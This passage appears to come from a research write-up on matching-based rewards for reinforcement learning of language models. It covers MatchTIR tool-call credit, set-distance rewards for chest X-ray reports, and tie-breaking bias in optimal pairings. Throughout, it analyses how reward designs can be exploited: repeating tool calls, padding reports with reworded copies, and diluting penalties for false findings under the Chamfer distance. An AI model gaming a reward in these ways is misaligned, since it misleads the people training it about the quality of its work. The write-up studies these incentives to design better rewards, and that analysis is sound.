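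With λ = 0, an extra call earns nothing but is barely penalized. A model that requests Paris, Rome and Paris again in separate turns earns 2 for its calls, the same as a model that stops after Rome. If a turn contains several calls, the method averages their rewards, so an extra call in the same turn does lower the reward. Raising λ made the trained model's calls more precise but slightly lowered its success rate, possibly because the model avoided some calls it needed.

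The soft assignment uses an optimal coupling instead. The model's calls share a total weight of 1, as do the reference calls, and each model call's reward is the sum of its similarities to the reference calls, weighted by the coupling. With equal weights, the two correct calls receive 0.5 each, and the three Paris calls receive 0.83 in total. Several attempts can now share the credit for one reference call, but the total credit is still limited.

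### What the comparisons show about the cap

Qu and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the spread within the group. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat what it did, and a negative one makes it less likely. In their version, each turn's advantage is the sum of one for the whole attempt and one based only on rewards from that turn onwards, with a discount factor of 0.9. The final turn earns a separate reward of up to 1 for the answer.

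The table gives average scores over three tool-use benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.78 | 33.99 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 31.32 | 34.92 |
| Best other method tested | 33.82 | 36.61 |
| Soft assignment | 34.45 | 38.54 |
| Hard assignment | 36.07 | 39.92 |

Hard assignment did better than soft assignment on every benchmark average for both models. Qu and colleagues suggest this is because soft assignment gives partial credit to calls that are nearly right but fail when the model runs them. This can't be the whole explanation, because hard assignment also gives partial credit, such as the 2/3 for the wrong city. The two versions also differ in scale. Three correct calls in separate turns earn 3 under hard assignment but only 1 under soft assignment, so soft assignment gives calls less weight relative to the final answer.

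Either way, the comparison doesn't test the cap, since both versions have one. The ablation, in which Qu and colleagues removed parts of the method, doesn't test it either. They ran it with hard assignment on Qwen3-8B and one benchmark. The version that rewarded only the final answer, with a single advantage per attempt, scored 34.63. Adding the matched-call rewards raised the score to 36.86, and adding the per-turn advantages raised it to 39.28. Removing the final-answer reward while keeping both kinds of advantage lowered it to 36.96. These results are good evidence that rewards for individual calls help, but every version with such rewards also limits repeated matches. The study lacks a control in which each call's reward is its highest similarity to any reference call, with everything else unchanged.

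The trained models also made fewer calls, and a larger share of them succeeded. For Qwen3-8B, the number of calls fell from 1,593 to 1,373 and the success rate rose from 19% to 28%. The cap should have this effect, but the comparison is with the untrained model, so any part of the training could have caused the change.

### Matching the sentences of a medical report

Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, use similar rewards to train models that write chest X-ray reports. The findings in such a report can come in any order. The method therefore splits a report into sentences, uses a fixed network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and compares the results with the sentences of the radiologist's report as two unordered sets. The distance between two sentences is 0 if their lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The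 reward for each section of the report is 1 − D, where D is one of several distances between the sets:

- The Chamfer distance finds the nearest reference sentence for each generated sentence, and the nearest generated sentence for each reference sentence. It averages the distances in each direction and then averages the two results. It has no limit on how often a sentence can be matched.
- The Hausdorff distance uses the same nearest matches but keeps only the largest distance.
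- One-to-one assignment pairs every sentence in the shorter report with a different sentence in the longer one. One version matches any leftover sentences to their nearest neighbours, and another adds a fixed penalty α for each leftover sentence.
- Optimal transport gives both reports a total mass of 1, as in the Wasserstein distance.
- Partial transport moves only part of the mass. In one version, this part is the smaller number of sentences divided by the larger.

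For example, suppose the radiologist's report has four findings, any two of which are 0.4 apart. The model states its findings correctly but may repeat or omit some. (Assume it rewords each repeat slightly, so that the copies count as separate sentences at almost no distance from each other.) The rewards are:

| Generated report | Chamfer | Hausdorff | One-to-one, nearest neighbour for leftovers | One-to-one, α = 0.1 | Optimal transport | Partial transport |
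|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four findings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four, plus four more copies of the first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1 |
| The first finding four times | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The first finding once | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1 |

(The transport rewards are lower partly because Gulluk and colleagues first rescale the distances so that the largest is 1. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

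Only optimal transport and the version that penalizes unmatched sentences discourage adding sentences to a report that is already complete. One-to-one matching isn't enough by itself, because the incentives also depend on how the reward treats unmatched sentences. With partial transport, a report that mentions only one of four findings earns the full reward, since partial transport has to move only a quarter of the mass.

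Under the Chamfer distance, repetition can even reduce the penalty for a mistake. If the model gets three findings right and replaces the fourth with a false one that is 0.4 from everything in the reference, the reward is 0.90. Adding four copies of a correct finding raises it to 0.925, because the false finding now makes up a smaller share of the report. Under optimal transport, the same four copies lower the reward from 0.75 to 0.50.

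### Results without a matching limit

Gulluk and colleagues found the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances the most useful for training, and their training tables cover only these two. Neither has a capacity limit. They trained three models on each of two datasets, with five random seeds. One of their measures, CheXbert F1, checks whether the two reports mention the same medical conditions. On the findings section, its average over the three models was:

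| Dataset | Before reinforcement learning | Chamfer reward | Hausdorff reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXGradient | 0.688 | 0.718 | 0.699 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.515 |

A reward without a limit can therefore improve reports, at least when the model has already learned from real ones. These scores don't count repeated sentences, so padding would be easy to miss, but two other measures give some indirect evidence. On MIMIC-CXR, the single-word BLEU scores of both Qwen models trained with the Chamfer reward fell from about 0.34 to 0.25, which padding could cause. But their METEOR scores, which mainly reflect how much of the reference a report covers, also fell, from about 0.32 to 0.28. Padding alone shouldn't reduce coverage, so these reports were more likely too short than too repetitive.

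A different experiment does use one-to-one assignment. The program generates five reports for an image and picks the one closest to a sample of 5,000 training reports. Across four commercial models, picking at random gave an average CheXbert F1 of 0.637. Using the Chamfer distance raised this to 0.676 and one-to-one assignment raised it to 0.678, so requiring one-to-one matches made almost no difference.

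This is a weak test because the commercial models never trained on either distance, so they couldn't have learned to exploit it. Similarly, the support reward that Dong and colleagues tested failed only when the agent could explore.

### When several pairings are equally good

Hard assignment chooses a pairing with the highest total similarity, but several pairings can tie. Suppose the reference call is for the weather in Paris on Monday. The model's first call is for Paris on Tuesday, and its second is for Rome on Monday. Each call has one wrong value and a similarity of 0.75, but only one can be paired with the reference call. Either pairing gives a total of 0.75, so the choice affects only which turn gets the credit.

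In *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* (August 2026), Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar measured how often such ties matter in MatchTIR. They audited the released Qwen3-4B model on 200 of its training tasks, with four attempts per task. Of the 800 attempts, 495 contained two to eight calls. For each of those attempts, a program computed every set of rewards that an optimal pairing could produce.

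In 93 of the 495 attempts (18.8%), the calls were not all identical and at least one call's reward could differ by 0.10 or more between equally good pairings. Zhang and colleagues examined the advantages in 20 tasks with such ties. In 14 of them, the sign of at least one advantage depended on which pairing the program used, so training could encourage or discourage the same behaviour. A second sample with different tasks and random seeds gave a similar result, 14 of 22.

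The 18.8% is probably higher than the share in the full training data, because Zhang and colleagues chose half of the tasks for having a repeated tool name in the reference calls. Among attempts with no repeated calls, the share was 7.1%, so repeated calls cause many of the ties but not all.

The figure of 14 out of 20 also assumes the per-turn advantages that Qu and colleagues describe. In the released code, these depend on a setting that is off by default, and the public example script doesn't visibly turn it on. With the setting off, the number of affected tasks falls to 6 out of 20, and to 0 out of 7 after excluding attempts with repeated calls or tool errors. Zhang and colleagues don't know which setting Qu and colleagues used for the released model.

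### Why earlier calls win ties

The released program lists every possible pair in the order the model made its calls. It then sorts the pairs by similarity, keeping tied pairs in their original order, and goes down the list, accepting each pair whose two calls are still unmatched. The earlier of two equally good calls therefore always gets the reference call. In the example, Paris on Tuesday earns 0.75 and Rome on Monday earns nothing. In every attempt that Zhang and colleagues checked, this procedure reached the highest possible total, so the program favoured earlier calls without making any matching errors.

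To measure the bias, they compared each call's reward with its average over all the distinct sets of rewards that optimal pairings could produce. Relative to that average, calls in the first half of an attempt earned 0.196 more than calls in the second half, and 0.174 more in the second sample. When they gave the program the calls in reverse order, the total rewards stayed the same, but at least one advantage changed sign in 13 of the 20 tasks and in 14 of the 22. Randomizing the order removed the bias on average.

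Rewarding the earlier call makes sense if the later one only repeats it. But if the first call fails because of a temporary error and an identical second call succeeds, the program rewards the failed call. Zhang and colleagues accept that earlier calls may deserve priority, but argue that a method should state that rule explicitly.

When a tie changes one attempt's reward for a turn, it also changes the advantages of the other attempts, even those without ties, because GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average. In the second sample, seven tasks had an attempt whose advantage changed sign only because of ties in other attempts.

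One remedy is to use an advantage only if its sign is the same under every optimal pairing. In the affected tasks, this kept 76% of the nonzero advantages in the first sample and 70% in the second. Another is to average over the optimal pairings, but the result depends on whether the program averages before or after it compares attempts within the group.

The practical effect may be small. In 11 cases in the second sample, ties in other attempts changed the sign of an advantage. For these cases, Zhang and colleagues computed how different pairings would change the training update to one set of 2,560 model parameters. The median angle between the possible updates was about 11 degrees, so they mostly pointed the same way. Nobody has yet trained otherwise identical models with different tie rules to see whether the finished models differ.

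### What carries over to PWIL

PWIL also favours earlier steps, as with the agent that stands still in the corridor. This is useful there because the first step copies the expert and the later steps are excess.

In PWIL, ties between demonstration samples can change the total reward, as they do for the agent that crosses between branches on the fork. Ties between optimal pairings in MatchTIR never change the total, because the program has the whole attempt before it pairs anything. For the same reason, an early call can't use up a reference call that a later one needs for the best total. The good results with hard assignment are therefore little evidence of how well greedy matching works during an episode.

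They also provide little evidence about PWIL's hidden-mass problem. A language model's context includes its earlier calls, so the model can distinguish a third request for Paris from the first. GRPO also has no critic that would have to average over different histories.

The limit is simpler in MatchTIR because its items are discrete. Under hard assignment, a reference call can be credited only once, however many calls the model makes, and a surplus call earns nothing. In PWIL, a surplus step still earns some reward, and a sample's capacity depends on episode length. Soft assignment with equal weights is more like PWIL in this respect. If the model makes eight calls and there are two reference calls, each reference call can be matched to four of them, so asking for Paris and Rome four times each earns the same total reward as asking for each once.
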